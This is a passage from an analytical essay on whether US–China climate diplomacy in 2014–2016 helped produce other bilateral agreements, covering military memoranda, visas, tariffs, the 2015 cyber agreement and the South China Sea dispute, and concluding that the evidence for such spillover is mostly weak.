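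The new measures marked an important change in China's position, though The Daily Signal thought they sounded very much like a maritime agreement that the two defence ministries signed in 1998 and a code that Western Pacific navies adopted earlier in 2014. China had long argued that only adversaries, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, needed such agreements. It gave up that argument by signing the new measures. The rules for ships also applied within 200 nautical miles of China's coast, where Beijing objects to American surveillance.

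Glaser's *Summit Provides Renewed Momentum for Better Ties* gives the best account of how this happened. The two countries had discussed such measures since 1998. Xi proposed both memoranda when he met Obama at Sunnylands in June 2013, and later ordered the Chinese military to finish them before Obama's visit. Xinhua's *Xi talks with Obama, pledges commitment to new-type of major-country relations* (2014) reported that he wanted "a new type of military relations", which would match the broader "new type" of relationship he was urging on Washington. Obama never endorsed the slogan, so practical agreements were a way for Xi to give it some content. The Americans wanted to prevent accidents, and a dangerous interception of a US patrol aircraft in August 2014 had made this more urgent.

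Xi therefore changed China's position about seventeen months before he and Obama announced the climate deal, so the deal can't explain the change. The two presidents' agreement on HFCs, the refrigerant gases, doesn't explain it well either. They reached that agreement at Sunnylands, the same meeting where Xi proposed the military measures, before anyone could have seen whether China and the United States would keep their word on HFCs. The HFC agreement and the military proposal both look like products of a new Chinese president's wish to start well with Obama.

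The militaries added two annexes in September 2015, on encounters between aircraft and crisis communication. Lawrence and her colleagues had warned that disputes over American reconnaissance flights could delay the air rules, so finishing them on time was an achievement. The 2014 memorandum had already set 2015 as the target, and Xi's state visit to Washington provided another deadline, so the militaries had reasons to finish then apart from any trust built in the climate talks. That trust could in principle have helped, since climate cooperation had gone well for the previous ten months.

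Washington also wanted advance notice of ballistic missile launches. China had agreed to exchange such notices with Russia in 2009 but was wary of doing so with the United States. The two sides promised only to keep discussing additional annexes on notification, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Missile notices would have been a natural next step if China's leaders had become much more willing to rely on the United States.

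The 2015 list includes one fairly clear case of a military agreement leading to another. The two coast guards agreed in principle to negotiate their own rules of behaviour by consulting the rules the navies had adopted. That would be spillover, but between two very similar maritime agreements, and the coast guards had an existing text to copy.

### Visas

On 10 November 2014 the White House announced that each country would extend the validity of its business and tourist visas from one year to ten, and of its student visas from one year to five. Ten years was the longest validity American law allowed, according to a White House fact sheet.

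The American motive for the visa agreement was mostly economic. Chinese visitors had contributed $21.1 billion to the US economy in 2013, and the White House expected this to reach nearly $85 billion a year by 2021, as the number of visitors rose from 1.8 million to 7.3 million. The Chinese newspaper People's Daily called the agreement the most historic step in personal exchanges since 1972, and Chinese experts told Glaser that many citizens took it as a sign of American respect.

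The White House summary of the visit omits when the visa talks began and who proposed the change, so their timing can't help determine whether climate played a part. Tourism revenue alone would have been enough reason for Washington to make the change.

The goodwill also had narrow limits, and the agreement on visas for tourists and students did not lead to one on visas for reporters. Several American news organisations, including the New York Times, were having trouble getting reporters into China. At the presidents' press conference, a Times reporter asked Xi whether it was time to extend the new arrangements to foreign correspondents. Xi replied that the foreign press should obey China's laws and reflect on why some journalists had been refused visas.

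### Technology tariffs

The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 abolished tariffs on many high-tech products among participating members of the World Trade Organization. Talks to add newer products broke down in the summer of 2013 and stopped again that November. China had tried to keep many products off the list to protect its industries, including semiconductors.

On 11 November 2014, US trade representative Michael Froman announced a breakthrough in tariff talks with China. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2014), American and Chinese negotiators had settled their differences the night before. Their understanding covered more than 200 product categories and about $1 trillion in yearly trade. The Americans cared most about goods they already exported despite high tariffs, such as advanced semiconductors, which some countries taxed at up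 to 25%. Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser, added that the subject had come up at Sunnylands.

China's reasons for giving way are less clear. Some American business representatives saw the tariff talks as a test of whether Beijing was serious about the economic reforms it had outlined in November 2013, so a concession would have made those reforms more credible. China was also hosting the summit of APEC, whose members had repeatedly called for the talks to finish.

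Froman was probably the person best placed to carry trust from climate to trade. In the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Michael Froman* (2019), he describes chairing the Major Economies Forum, a group of large emitters that discussed climate, in 2009. He and Stern often met Xie Zhenhua, China's climate negotiator, together with the Chinese official who prepared G20 summits. Yet when Froman announced the tariff breakthrough, he credited the negotiators' work on the product list and the usefulness of APEC, and did not mention climate. The climate deal was still secret that morning, so he had little reason to mention it. But by some accounts its text was not quite final either, so the Chinese trade negotiators could hardly have been responding to its success.

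### Ebola

When Rice visited Beijing in September 2014, she asked for Chinese help with the Ebola epidemic spreading in West Africa. China contributed about $130 million to the international response, and American and Chinese health workers served together in Liberia.

CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* summarises a history of this cooperation by Gayle Smith, a former head of the US Agency for International Development. Obama told his staff to seek help from the whole international community. In Smith's account, the administration approached China because it wanted to show American leadership by ending the epidemic quickly and needed Chinese resources to do so, not as part of its China policy. Rhodes thought China wanted a role that matched its economic and political standing.

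The two countries had also worked together on HIV/AIDS in the early 2000s, when they still disagreed about climate, so they evidently didn't need a climate partnership to cooperate on disease. By September 2015 they had agreed to help the African Union set up a disease control centre and to strengthen health services in West Africa. Their cooperation on Ebola seems to have led to this further cooperation on health.

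### Iran and North Korea

China and the United States were already negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme, alongside Russia, Britain, France and Germany. The day before the climate announcement, Rhodes said China had played a constructive role in those talks. The two countries had also agreed on UN sanctions against Iran in June 2010, six months after their quarrel in Copenhagen. Their cooperation on Iran therefore began before the climate partnership and continued despite a low point in climate diplomacy.

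After the Iran nuclear agreement of July 2015, China and the United States jointly led the group that was to redesign the Arak reactor so that it could not produce plutonium suitable for weapons. The climate announcement came earlier, so it could have had some influence, but the work was needed because the nuclear agreement required a new design. This cooperation is closer to Haas's technical spillover, in which one arrangement needs another to make it work, than to a result of trust built in the climate talks.

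In 2014 the two presidents agreed on their aim for North Korea but expressed it differently. In the American Presidency Project's transcript, Obama says North Korea cannot have both nuclear weapons and economic development, while Xi calls for dialogue and a return to the six-party talks, the stalled negotiations among North Korea, its neighbours and the United States. In March 2016 both countries voted for much harsher UN sanctions, after North Korea tested a nuclear device in January and launched a long-range rocket in February.

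China had also voted for sanctions after each of North Korea's three earlier nuclear tests, in 2006, 2009 and 2013. The January 2016 test explains why new sanctions came that year, but not why China accepted such tough ones. Climate cooperation might have contributed to that, but showing it would require testimony from someone who negotiated the resolution. The statements from the 2014 summit are too early to provide it.

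### The investment treaty

An investment treaty would have given companies from each country more access to the other's market and more protection there. Negotiations started in 2008, under George W. Bush. By 2014 both presidents wanted the treaty, and China Daily's *Consensus reached at Xi-Obama meeting* (2014) reported that the two countries would try to agree on the main issues in the text by the end of the year and would begin negotiating the "negative list" of industries that stay closed to foreign investors in 2015.

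Both sides improved their lists in September 2015, the month Xi visited Washington. The two presidents then called the treaty "a top economic priority" and promised to intensify the negotiations. Obama left office in January 2017 without a treaty.

If trust from climate cooperation helped with hard economic issues, it should have helped with the treaty. Both presidents supported the treaty throughout the period when climate cooperation was going best, but they still did not get it. Trust may have helped, but not enough to overcome two obstacles. The treaty would have threatened powerful companies in China by opening whole industries, and it needed the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate.

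| Agreement | When it began | Who wanted it, and why | Connection with climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military memoranda, 2014 | Discussed since 1998; Xi proposed both in June 2013 | Xi, to build a "new type" of military relations; Washington, to prevent accidents | Same leaders and summit |
| Air and crisis annexes, 2015 | Air rules planned in the 2014 memorandum | Washington made the air rules a priority | Same summit as the second climate statement |
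| Longer visas, 2014 | Unclear | Washington, for tourism revenue; China's motive is less clear | Same summit |
| Technology tariffs, 2014 | Talks broke down in summer 2013 and later resumed | Washington, for exports; Beijing perhaps to show it was serious about reform | Same summit; Froman had worked on both issues |
| Ebola response, 2014–2015 | During the 2014 epidemic | Washington, for Chinese resources; Beijing, for its standing | Rice discussed both in Beijing |
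| Iran agreement and Arak, 2015 | Years before the climate deal | Both, to keep Iran from building a bomb | None established |
| North Korea sanctions, 2016 | After the January 2016 test; earlier rounds from 2006 | Both opposed North Korea's weapons, but Xi stressed dialogue | None established |
| Investment treaty, unfinished | 2008 | Both presidents, for investment and access to markets | Same summits, but no treaty |

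### How one summit can produce several agreements

A planned summit can produce several agreements at once without any of them causing another. Suppose a president learns in spring that a foreign leader will visit in November, and tells every ministry to have something ready to sign. Three ministries have nearly finished talks on climate, tariffs and military safety, and all three meet the deadline. The other two ministries would still have signed if the climate talks had failed, but all three agreements might have slipped into the next year if the visitor had cancelled.

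Much of what happened in 2014 fits this pattern. Xi told his military to finish the memoranda before Obama arrived. Chinese officials brought the climate deal forward from 2015, and the tariff negotiators finished during the APEC meetings themselves. China Digital Times quotes Obama as later telling American executives that his meeting with Xi had produced "significant deliverables". Froman called such a meeting an "action forcing event" when speaking of a G20 summit in 2009.

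Both leaders also had their own reasons to want many agreements. According to Fortune (2014), Obama, with two years left in office, wanted cooperation with China to be part of his legacy in Asia, while Xi wanted American recognition of a new relationship between major powers. Sun Zhe, who ran a centre on US–China relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that Xi was keen to show he wanted better ties. In the report carried by Lincoln Daily News, Sun added that the two countries would have to work together even if they had no "political trust" for another five to ten years, so he could welcome the agreements without thinking that trust had produced them.

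The Washington summit of September 2015 produced an even longer list, which included the second climate statement, the military annexes, an order for 300 Boeing aircraft, an agreement on film distribution and hygiene rules for American industrial tallow. The climate talks had no plausible bearing on the tallow rules. Officials who need results for a summit will announce almost anything that is ready, so an agreement's appearance beside a climate statement is very weak evidence that the climate talks helped to produce it.

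Hu Jintao's 2011 state visit to Washington, which produced no climate breakthrough, also steadied the relationship for a while, according to the Brookings commentary, before tensions returned within months. One earlier visit doesn't prove much, but it suggests that a summit could improve relations without such a breakthrough.

Agreements reached between summits are more informative, because a shared deadline doesn't explain them. The Ebola response and the North Korea sanctions both came between summits, but an epidemic and a nuclear test explain their timing. It would also help to know whether the military or tariff talks slowed in late October 2014, when Podesta and Stern left Beijing without a climate deal. A slowdown would suggest that officials in those talks were waiting to see whether the climate talks succeeded.

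The participants' explanations point mostly to the summit and the relationship as a whole. Obama said that the climate deal "shows what's possible when we work together", which makes it an example for others to follow, but he did not say it had produced the other agreements. He presented the military memoranda as the result of discussing differences openly. He credited private conversations between leaders and contact between ordinary people with helping to overcome mistrust. He and Xi had just talked privately for about four and a half hours, and the new visas would encourage contact between ordinary people. Baucus, his ambassador, said in Caixin's *U.S. Ambassador in Beijing on Getting It Right* (2014) that the tone of the presidents' long discussion had impressed him. If that discussion did build trust, the trust came from the summit.

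Some American officials wanted better relations with China to help produce a climate agreement, rather than the reverse. The Diplomat (2024) reports that improving relations was a key part of the strategy for reaching a climate agreement when Kerry became secretary of state in 2013. Better relations could have helped with tariffs or military safety at the same time.

The climate announcement may still have helped indirectly. It was the most celebrated result of the Beijing summit, and its success may have made both presidents keener to meet again and have more to announce. If that brought Xi to Washington sooner, or made his officials work harder before he came, the climate announcement contributed a little to the air rules of 2015. But a return visit was likely anyway after Obama's trip to Beijing, and the two militaries had already promised to finish those rules that year.

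## The cyber agreement of September 2015

On 25 September 2015, the day they issued their second climate statement, Obama and Xi also promised that neither government would hack into companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. If trust from the climate talks helped settle any other dispute, this is one of the most likely cases, because the same two presidents made both commitments on the same visit and Obama had sought the promise on hacking since he first met Xi as president in June 2013. But the same visit also produced the rules on tallow, so the shared date is weak evidence that the climate talks helped. Judging whether they did requires knowing what led China to agree, and when.

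### Spying for the state and spying for companies

The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017) explains that Washington accepts that governments spy on each other for national security, but objects when a government steals from foreign companies to help its own. Many analysts expected China to reject this distinction, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. China regarded all hacking as a contribution to national power. It was also unlikely to believe American denials after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed in 2013 that the agency had reportedly hacked Chinese telecoms companies and the Brazilian energy company Petrobras.

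The two governments set up a working group on cyber issues in 2013. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking into American companies, including US Steel and SolarWorld, to benefit Chinese state-owned firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* calls this the most direct confrontation over Chinese state hacking up to that point. China's foreign ministry dismissed the charges as "purely fictitious", according to DW's *China summons US ambassador*. Xinhua's *China suspends cyber working group activities with US* (2014) reported that it suspended the working group the same day, citing Washington's "lack of sincerity".

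The secret climate talks continued, including at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue that July. Pennington (2014), in *US seeks resumption of cyber talks with China*, reported that American officials planned to use the same dialogue to ask China to reopen the cyber group. China could have suspended the climate talks too, but it retaliated only by suspending the cyber group. This is good evidence that China kept the two issues separate, even during a serious dispute. Chinese officials were still hesitant about a climate deal in July, but they had been before the charges too.

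The climate announcement of November 2014 did little to ease the cyber dispute. Glaser (2015) recorded growing friction over hacking between May and August 2015. On the day of the second climate statement, Sandalow (2015) asked in *Innovation and Intellectual Property* why the two countries worked so well together on climate when tensions over cyber security and other issues were high.

### The threat of sanctions

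In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed him to impose sanctions on people and organisations responsible for serious hacking. In June, American officials blamed China for a breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. David Shedd, a former intelligence official, told Foreign Policy that the hackers had stolen 22 to 23 million security files.

The breach increased the pressure on the White House to respond. But according to CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015), officials left it out of the sanctions they were preparing because they regarded it as traditional intelligence work. The sanctions were for companies that had profited from stolen secrets. At the end of August, *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015) reported that officials expected to target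 about five companies but had not made a final decision.

According to *Xi's First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello, 2016), the best account of the next four weeks, the administration turned to sanctions because it was frustrated by three years of Chinese non-cooperation, and someone leaked the plan in time to force action before Xi's visit. Rice was in Beijing on 28 and 29 August, and apparently warned that the summit would suffer if China did nothing. Xi agreed to send an envoy.

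The envoy was Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member in charge of domestic security. He arrived in Washington on 9 September for four days of talks, including an all-night meeting. Fortune (2015) cites reports that the two sides reached "substantial agreement" and that American officials held back the sanctions to avoid "casting a shadow over Xi's visit". Another unnamed American official said that China's goal had clearly been to keep the issue from disrupting the visit.

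On 15 September China's foreign ministry said that it would hold accountable anyone who hacked from Chinese territory. Around the same time, China arrested a handful of people it linked to the personnel breach. Obama kept up the pressure on 16 September, calling the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. On 21 September Rice said that state-sponsored hacking put "enormous strain" on the relationship, as Reuters (2015) reported.

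### What the two governments promised

The White House published the terms on 25 September:

| Subject | What they agreed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Neither government will conduct or "knowingly support" theft by computer that is intended to give companies a competitive advantage | Any limit on spying for political or military purposes |
| Investigations | To respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and to report on the results | Any duty to act against national law |
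| Rules for states | To promote norms of behaviour with other countries, and to create a senior experts group | An agreed list of those norms |
| Dialogue | Ministers to meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that, with a hotline for problems | Inspection by outsiders, or penalties |

Glaser and Vitello say the two countries also promised not to attack each other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in peacetime. The White House text contains no such promise. It only welcomes a July 2015 report by a group of United Nations experts on norms in cyberspace, and the idea may have come from that report.

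The main promise depends on intent, which is hard to prove. A stolen design for navigation equipment could help an army, a company or both, and an investigator who finds the theft may never learn who used the design. Because the promise includes the word "knowingly", a government can also claim that it did not know what its contractors were doing.

The agreement did not require Xi to admit anything. Three days earlier he had told the Wall Street Journal that his government did not steal commercial secrets in any form, and his promise was consistent with that denial. But he had accepted the American distinction between spying for commercial gain and spying for national security, and some Chinese analysts criticised him for it in private.

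Obama gave up little in return. In the transcript in the USC US-China Institute's *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015* (2015), he said he could still use sanctions, including for past hacking, and that the question was whether words would be "followed by actions". He evidently intended to check whether China kept its promise.

### Whether the hacking stopped

The new dialogue met on schedule in December 2015. The ministers repeated the promise on trade secrets, set guidelines for requesting help and agreed on procedures for the hotline. Xinhua reported afterwards that an investigation had found that criminals, not a state, carried out the personnel breach. The United States did not comment on that claim.

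American officials disagreed at first about whether China was complying. In November, the counterintelligence chief Bill Evanina said he had seen "no indication" of a change in China's behaviour, while anonymous officials told the Washington Post that the Chinese military had scaled back its commercial theft.

The American security company FireEye published the first detailed study, *Redline Drawn*, in June 2016. It reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, and counted every case since early 2013 in which it had seen one of them get into a victim's network remotely. The data came from the company's investigations and its monitoring of customers' networks. FireEye found 262 such intrusions, 182 in American networks and 80 in networks across 25 other countries.

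Active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Intrusions dropped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity.

Thirteen of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In the spring of 2016, three groups got into four firms connected with semiconductor manufacturing, though FireEye did not see them take any data. A FireEye analyst told FCW that China was rethinking how to use cyber espionage and was not necessarily "packing up and going home."

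These figures are an imperfect test of compliance. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so its count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. It also included all kinds of intrusions, even spying that the agreement allowed. But concealment alone probably does not explain so large a drop. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reported that American intelligence officials largely shared the study's conclusions. Security executives and government advisers thought that China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016). This is compatible with a decline that began before the agreement, because the promise may have required little more than China was already doing.

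The American view changed under Trump. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative's office concluded that China was still supporting cyber theft from American companies. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and senior American officials said this activity violated the 2015 promise. China's foreign ministry denied the accusation and said the United States had invented the facts. The charges covered hacking from 2006 to 2018, so they do not show when compliance broke down, if China had ever fully complied. By then Trump had also announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement and had started a trade war with China, so a breakdown at that point could fit almost any explanation of the original deal.

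### Why China agreed

The decline in hacking and the agreement probably had different causes. The decline began in mid-2014, before Xi had agreed to announce a climate target with Obama, so climate trust can't explain why it began. The charges against the five officers came only weeks before the decline, and FireEye thought the charges might have made Beijing reconsider. FireEye also credited public exposure of Chinese hacking, but it had published the best-known exposé, in 2013, and had some interest in believing that it worked.

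Xi's military reforms are another likely cause of the decline. He was cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which would include hacking for a friendly company. In February 2014 he also took charge of a new central body on internet security. The early crackdown could have contributed to the start of the decline, but he did not put the military's cyber units under a new force until the end of 2015, about a year and a half after the decline began.

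The reforms also made it easier for Xi to make the promise, since he would be giving up something he was already trying to control. But the threat of sanctions, rather than the reforms, explains why he sent Meng, a Politburo member, to Washington at short notice. More than nine months of successful climate cooperation had not produced an agreement on hacking, but Meng arrived ten days after the first reports of the sanctions plan.

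Xi's wish for a smooth visit made the threat of sanctions more effective. New sanctions in September would have embarrassed him on his first state visit to Washington, while the same sanctions in a quiet month might have brought only a protest. There is therefore little point in trying to decide whether the threat or the visit mattered more. The visit was also a deadline for the climate statement, so it influenced the timing of both the statement and the cyber agreement.

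Washington may also have held back the sanctions to protect climate cooperation. The restraint came just before a climate milestone, as the cost explanation predicts. But Washington reportedly wanted to protect the visit as a whole, and China had just made a concession on the issue in dispute. Officials may have counted the climate statement among the things they would lose if the visit went badly, though none is reported to have mentioned it.

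Rice was well placed to connect climate and cyber, since she had dealt with both in Beijing. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2015) on her August 2015 trip listed climate as a subject for more cooperation and cyber as a difference to confront. At the press conference on 25 September, Obama said the 2014 climate announcement had encouraged other countries to act, but he did not say it had helped with hacking. He hoped that candid conversations about disagreements would lead to progress. Xi wanted cyber security to become a source of growth in the relationship, but he did not mention climate as a model.

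This silence is fairly strong evidence against trust carry-over. Both presidents wanted to advertise the benefits of cooperation, so they had good reason to credit climate work if they believed it had made the cyber agreement possible. A memoir or private record could still show that climate work made Meng's talks easier. It could also show that the prospect of another climate success gave Xi more to lose and made him more anxious to save the visit. Climate work would then have helped without increasing his trust in Washington.

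Climate diplomacy gave Obama another chance to press Xi on hacking. He raised it again when they met during the Paris conference at the end of November, and afterwards he still described cyber as one of the "differences between our countries".

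## The South China Sea dispute while climate cooperation grew

On 25 September 2015, the day of the second climate statement and the cyber agreement, Xi tried to reassure Americans about the South China Sea. China had been building artificial islands there for almost two years, and he said it had no intention of militarising them. Within months China had three runways on the islands, and within three years it had reportedly put missiles there.

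China claims most of the South China Sea and marks the area on its maps with a line of nine dashes. Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan and Vietnam also claim parts of it. The United States takes no position on who owns the sea's islands, but it objects when a country claims more of the surrounding water than international law allows. The US Navy contests such claims by sailing through the water in what it calls freedom of navigation operations. It has conducted these operations around the world since 1979, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Asserts Freedom of Navigation in the South China Sea*.

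Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a natural island has territorial waters 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) wide. A reef that is under water at high tide has no territorial waters of its own, and piling sand on it doesn't create them. China built on seven reefs in the Spratly Islands, in the south of the sea, and legal scholars told Reuters that four of them had been under water at high tide.

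| Date | At sea | In climate diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | China declares an air defence zone over the East China Sea | Governments in Warsaw agree to call their pledges "contributions" |
| December 2013 | China begins building islands in the Spratlys | The US–China working group is eight months old |
| November 2014 | Building continues | Obama and Xi announce their targets |
| June 2015 | China has added more than 2,900 acres | Governments prepare for Paris |
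| 25 September 2015 | Xi says China does not intend to militarise the Spratlys | Second climate statement |
| 27 October 2015 | A US destroyer passes Subi Reef | The Paris conference is five weeks away |
| 31 March 2016 | Xi warns Obama about naval passages | Third climate statement |
| 12 July 2016 | A tribunal rejects much of China's claim | Both countries prepare to join the Paris Agreement |
| 3 September 2016 | Obama presses Xi on the law of the sea | Both countries join |
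| December 2016 | Satellite images show anti-aircraft guns on the islands | The agreement has been in force for a month |

The air defence zone is a useful baseline, although it was in a different sea. China told foreign aircraft to identify themselves when they entered a large area that included islands administered by Japan. Within days, the United States flew two B-52 bombers through the zone without giving notice. China was already pressing its maritime claims, and the United States was resisting them, a year before the climate announcement. China began its island building a month after it declared the zone, before Stern had telephoned Xie to propose a joint climate deal, so the partnership can't have caused it.

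### Looking for signs of trust

If trust had carried over from the climate talks, China might have slowed its building or explained what the islands were for, and American officials might have become more willing to take its word. China added 2,900 acres of land in about eighteen months, which included the secret climate talks and the seven months after the announcement. According to the Pentagon, that was 17 times as much land as all the other claimants combined had added in forty years. In June 2015 China said it would soon finish the landfill, but it then turned to constructing buildings and runways.

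Xi gave an assurance about militarisation in the South China Sea on the same day that he and Obama were promoting their climate partnership, but American officials did not take his word for it. *White House Moves to Reassure Allies With South China Sea Patrol*, a New York Times report republished by Senator Dan Sullivan's office, notes that Xi did not expand on the statement in his private talks with Obama. Officials said that one purpose of the naval passage a month later was to test his assurance.

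In February 2016 China placed HQ-9 anti-aircraft missiles on Woody Island in the Paracels, north of the Spratlys. When journalists asked about the missiles, Chinese spokespeople alluded to American naval passages (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). China had also put guns on the Spratlys by the end of that year, and in May 2018 American news reports, citing US intelligence, described anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest islands. Xi had spoken only of the Spratlys and only of intentions, and Chinese officials called the weapons defensive. It is therefore debatable whether he broke a promise, but any American who had relied on his statement would have been disappointed.

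The arbitration ruling of July 2016 is a less useful test of trust. In a case brought by the Philippines, a tribunal in The Hague found that China's claim to historic rights within the nine-dash line had no legal basis, and that building on a reef creates no new rights to the water around it. China rejected the ruling. It would probably have done so however much it trusted Washington, because accepting would have meant giving up a claim to waters it had taught its citizens to regard as theirs. Small steps, such as telling Washington in advance what it planned to install on a reef, would have been better evidence of trust, but China does not seem to have taken any.

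Events after the ruling show how well the two governments kept climate separate from the dispute. China and the United States joined the Paris Agreement together within eight weeks of it. In Hangzhou the same day, Obama urged Xi to respect the law of the sea, and China's foreign ministry told Washington to drop its "double standards", according to gCaptain, a shipping news site.

For about ten days, a Chinese destroyer followed the USS Lassen, the destroyer that made the October 2015 passage. The Lassen's captain said the two crews chatted by radio about pizza and Halloween. The navies' new rules for encounters at sea are a more likely reason for this friendly contact than the climate agreements.

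### Whether the dispute would otherwise have been worse

One could still argue that climate cooperation kept the dispute from getting worse. In April 2016, Ashley Townshend, an Australian foreign policy scholar, wrote that the White House's restraint had not stopped the island building, but that China had not yet militarised the Spratlys on a large scale or declared an air defence zone over the South China Sea. China also did not build on Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 140 miles from Manila, while Obama was in office, although American officers feared that spring that it was about to.

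It is hard to show why something did not happen. *What Went Wrong* (2020), an essay on US–China relations since 1989, examines which different decisions might have led to more cooperation and a lower risk of conflict. Applying that method here means identifying a particular decision that someone in Beijing would have made differently without the climate talks. Good evidence would be a memo in which Chinese officials gave the Paris conference as their reason for shelving a planned air defence zone, or testimony that someone had argued for calm after a near-collision in order to save the climate deal, but neither is publicly known.

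As a rough test, if climate cooperation had been holding China back, China should have become bolder after Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. China put missiles on the Spratlys within a year, but it had already installed guns there under Obama, and by the end of Trump's first term it still had not declared the air defence zone. China's restraint at Scarborough Shoal also has other possible explanations. An American aircraft carrier patrolled the sea in April 2016 with the defence secretary, Ash Carter, visiting on board, and in May the Philippines elected a president who wanted better relations with Beijing.

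Brookings' *Changing China policy* made a more modest case in June 2015, arguing that the dispute over the reefs should not turn the whole relationship into a rivalry and push cooperation aside. This is the argument for keeping the issues separate, and it requires only that the climate deal was worth having while the dispute went on, even if it did nothing to calm the dispute.

### The argument that cooperation cost Washington leverage

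Some critics think the partnership did harm because Beijing knew how much Obama wanted a climate agreement and could expect him to avoid a confrontation that might endanger it. In their view, China could keep building in the South China Sea while Washington counted Chinese climate promises as a success. The Daily Signal complained in 2015 that the benefits the administration claimed from cooperation, including a Chinese carbon market, avoided "strategic irritants" such as the South China Sea. In late 2020, Wright's *The risk of John Kerry following his own China policy* quoted a former Obama official who called Chinese diplomacy "a constant search for leverage" and said Kerry would give Beijing plenty of it. The official was warning about Kerry's coming job as Biden's climate envoy, not describing his record as secretary of state.

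The White House held the Navy back. By mid-May 2015 Carter had asked for options and the Pentagon was considering sending ships and aircraft close to the islands, but no ship went until 27 October. A defence official told Reuters of "repeated stalling" by the White House and State Department. Politico's *Obama team, military at odds over South China Sea* described naval commanders who wanted to sail close to the islands. Senator John McCain warned that staying outside 12 miles amounted to "de facto recognition" of China's claims.

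When the Lassen did go, it went in the least provocative way available. Warships may cross another country's territorial water if they pass straight through without military activity, which is called innocent passage. To show that a reef has no territorial water, a ship has to do something that innocent passage forbids, such as flying its helicopters. The Lassen flew none, because administration lawyers had concluded that Subi Reef might have territorial water after all, since it lies close to a natural island. The ship did challenge China's demand for advance notice by giving none. The Pentagon had also offered a passage near Mischief Reef, where no natural island is close enough to raise the same legal question and the ship would have had to do something bolder, but the White House did not approve it.

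Carter first explained the operation clearly in a letter to McCain on 22 December, as USNI News' *SECDEF Carter Clarifies South China Sea Freedom of Navigation Operation in Letter* (2016) reported. Governments had adopted the Paris Agreement ten days earlier. But McCain had written to Carter only on 9 November, and six weeks is not very long for a department to answer a senator, so the timing is weak evidence for the critics' view.

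### What the officials said about their reasons

The evidence that climate was a reason for this caution is much weaker than the evidence of the caution itself. The best evidence is a single clause in the Financial Times article *US Navy operations send muddled message to China*, where Sevastopulo and Dyer (2015) wrote that the White House chose the mildest option "partly to avoid antagonising China too much" before the Paris conference. They cited five people familiar with the operation for how the ship had sailed, but gave no source for the motive. It may well have come from the same people, so it deserves some weight, but it can't be checked.

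The Diplomat's *US Freedom of Navigation Challenges in South China Sea on Hold* (2017) goes further and says that Kerry "apparently" wanted no passages until the Paris talks were over. It gives no source and misdates Xi's state visit to March 2015. If Kerry did want this, he lost the argument, because the administration had agreed by late September to go ahead and the Lassen sailed five weeks before the conference opened. If the administration had put Paris first, it could easily have waited until the talks were over.

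The officials who spoke to Reuters in 2015 offered other reasons for the delay. They did not want the passage to look like retaliation for the theft of federal personnel records, since that would have weakened the claim that it was simply a matter of law. They also wanted to reduce the risk of a clash and avoid seeming to take sides on who owned the reefs. Reuters noted that the Iran nuclear talks and Xi's visit made the timing sensitive, but neither Reuters nor the officials cited climate as a reason.

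Carter lost many of these arguments, so he had more reason than most to blame the climate talks. In the Belfer Center's *Reflections on American Grand Strategy in Asia*, written after he left office, he complains about "ever-myopic" lawyers at the National Security Council and recalls Obama's instruction before his trips to Asia: "Don't go banging pots and pans over there." He says that Kerry's priorities in Asia were a Pacific trade pact and the climate agreement, which he calls a major success. But he attributes Obama's caution to a general suspicion of foreign policy experts who were too quick to favor confrontation, a suspicion Obama would presumably have had even without a climate conference.

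Ryan Hass, China director on Obama's National Security Council, gives the most direct denial. In Brookings' *Avoiding the climate canard in US-China relations*, he writes that climate negotiators "never were authorized to trade away other issues". He also rejects the idea that Obama wanted a stronger military response but held back because of the climate talks, and says he was in the room for those decisions. Hass was defending a policy he had helped to run, just as Biden was about to take office and revive the climate talks. His first point also doesn't address whether the administration went easy on China without trading anything.

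Ben Rhodes, one of Obama's closest advisers, was less categorical in 2021. He recalled that the 2014 democracy protests in Hong Kong came just as Washington was pressing China to do more on climate, and said that "there must be a trade-off there". He was talking about human rights, not the Navy, and was inferring a trade-off rather than remembering a decision.

### The argument over public language in 2016

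US restraint in 2016 applied mostly to what officials said. Admiral Harry Harris, the head of US Pacific Command, was urging a tougher response to the islands. Navy Times' *4-star admiral wants to confront China* reported, citing two unnamed defence officials, that Rice had imposed a "gag order" on military leaders before Xi came to Washington for the nuclear security summit at the end of March. One of the officials said that her request was in the notes of an 18 March meeting, and that she wanted to give the two presidents "maximum political maneuvering space".

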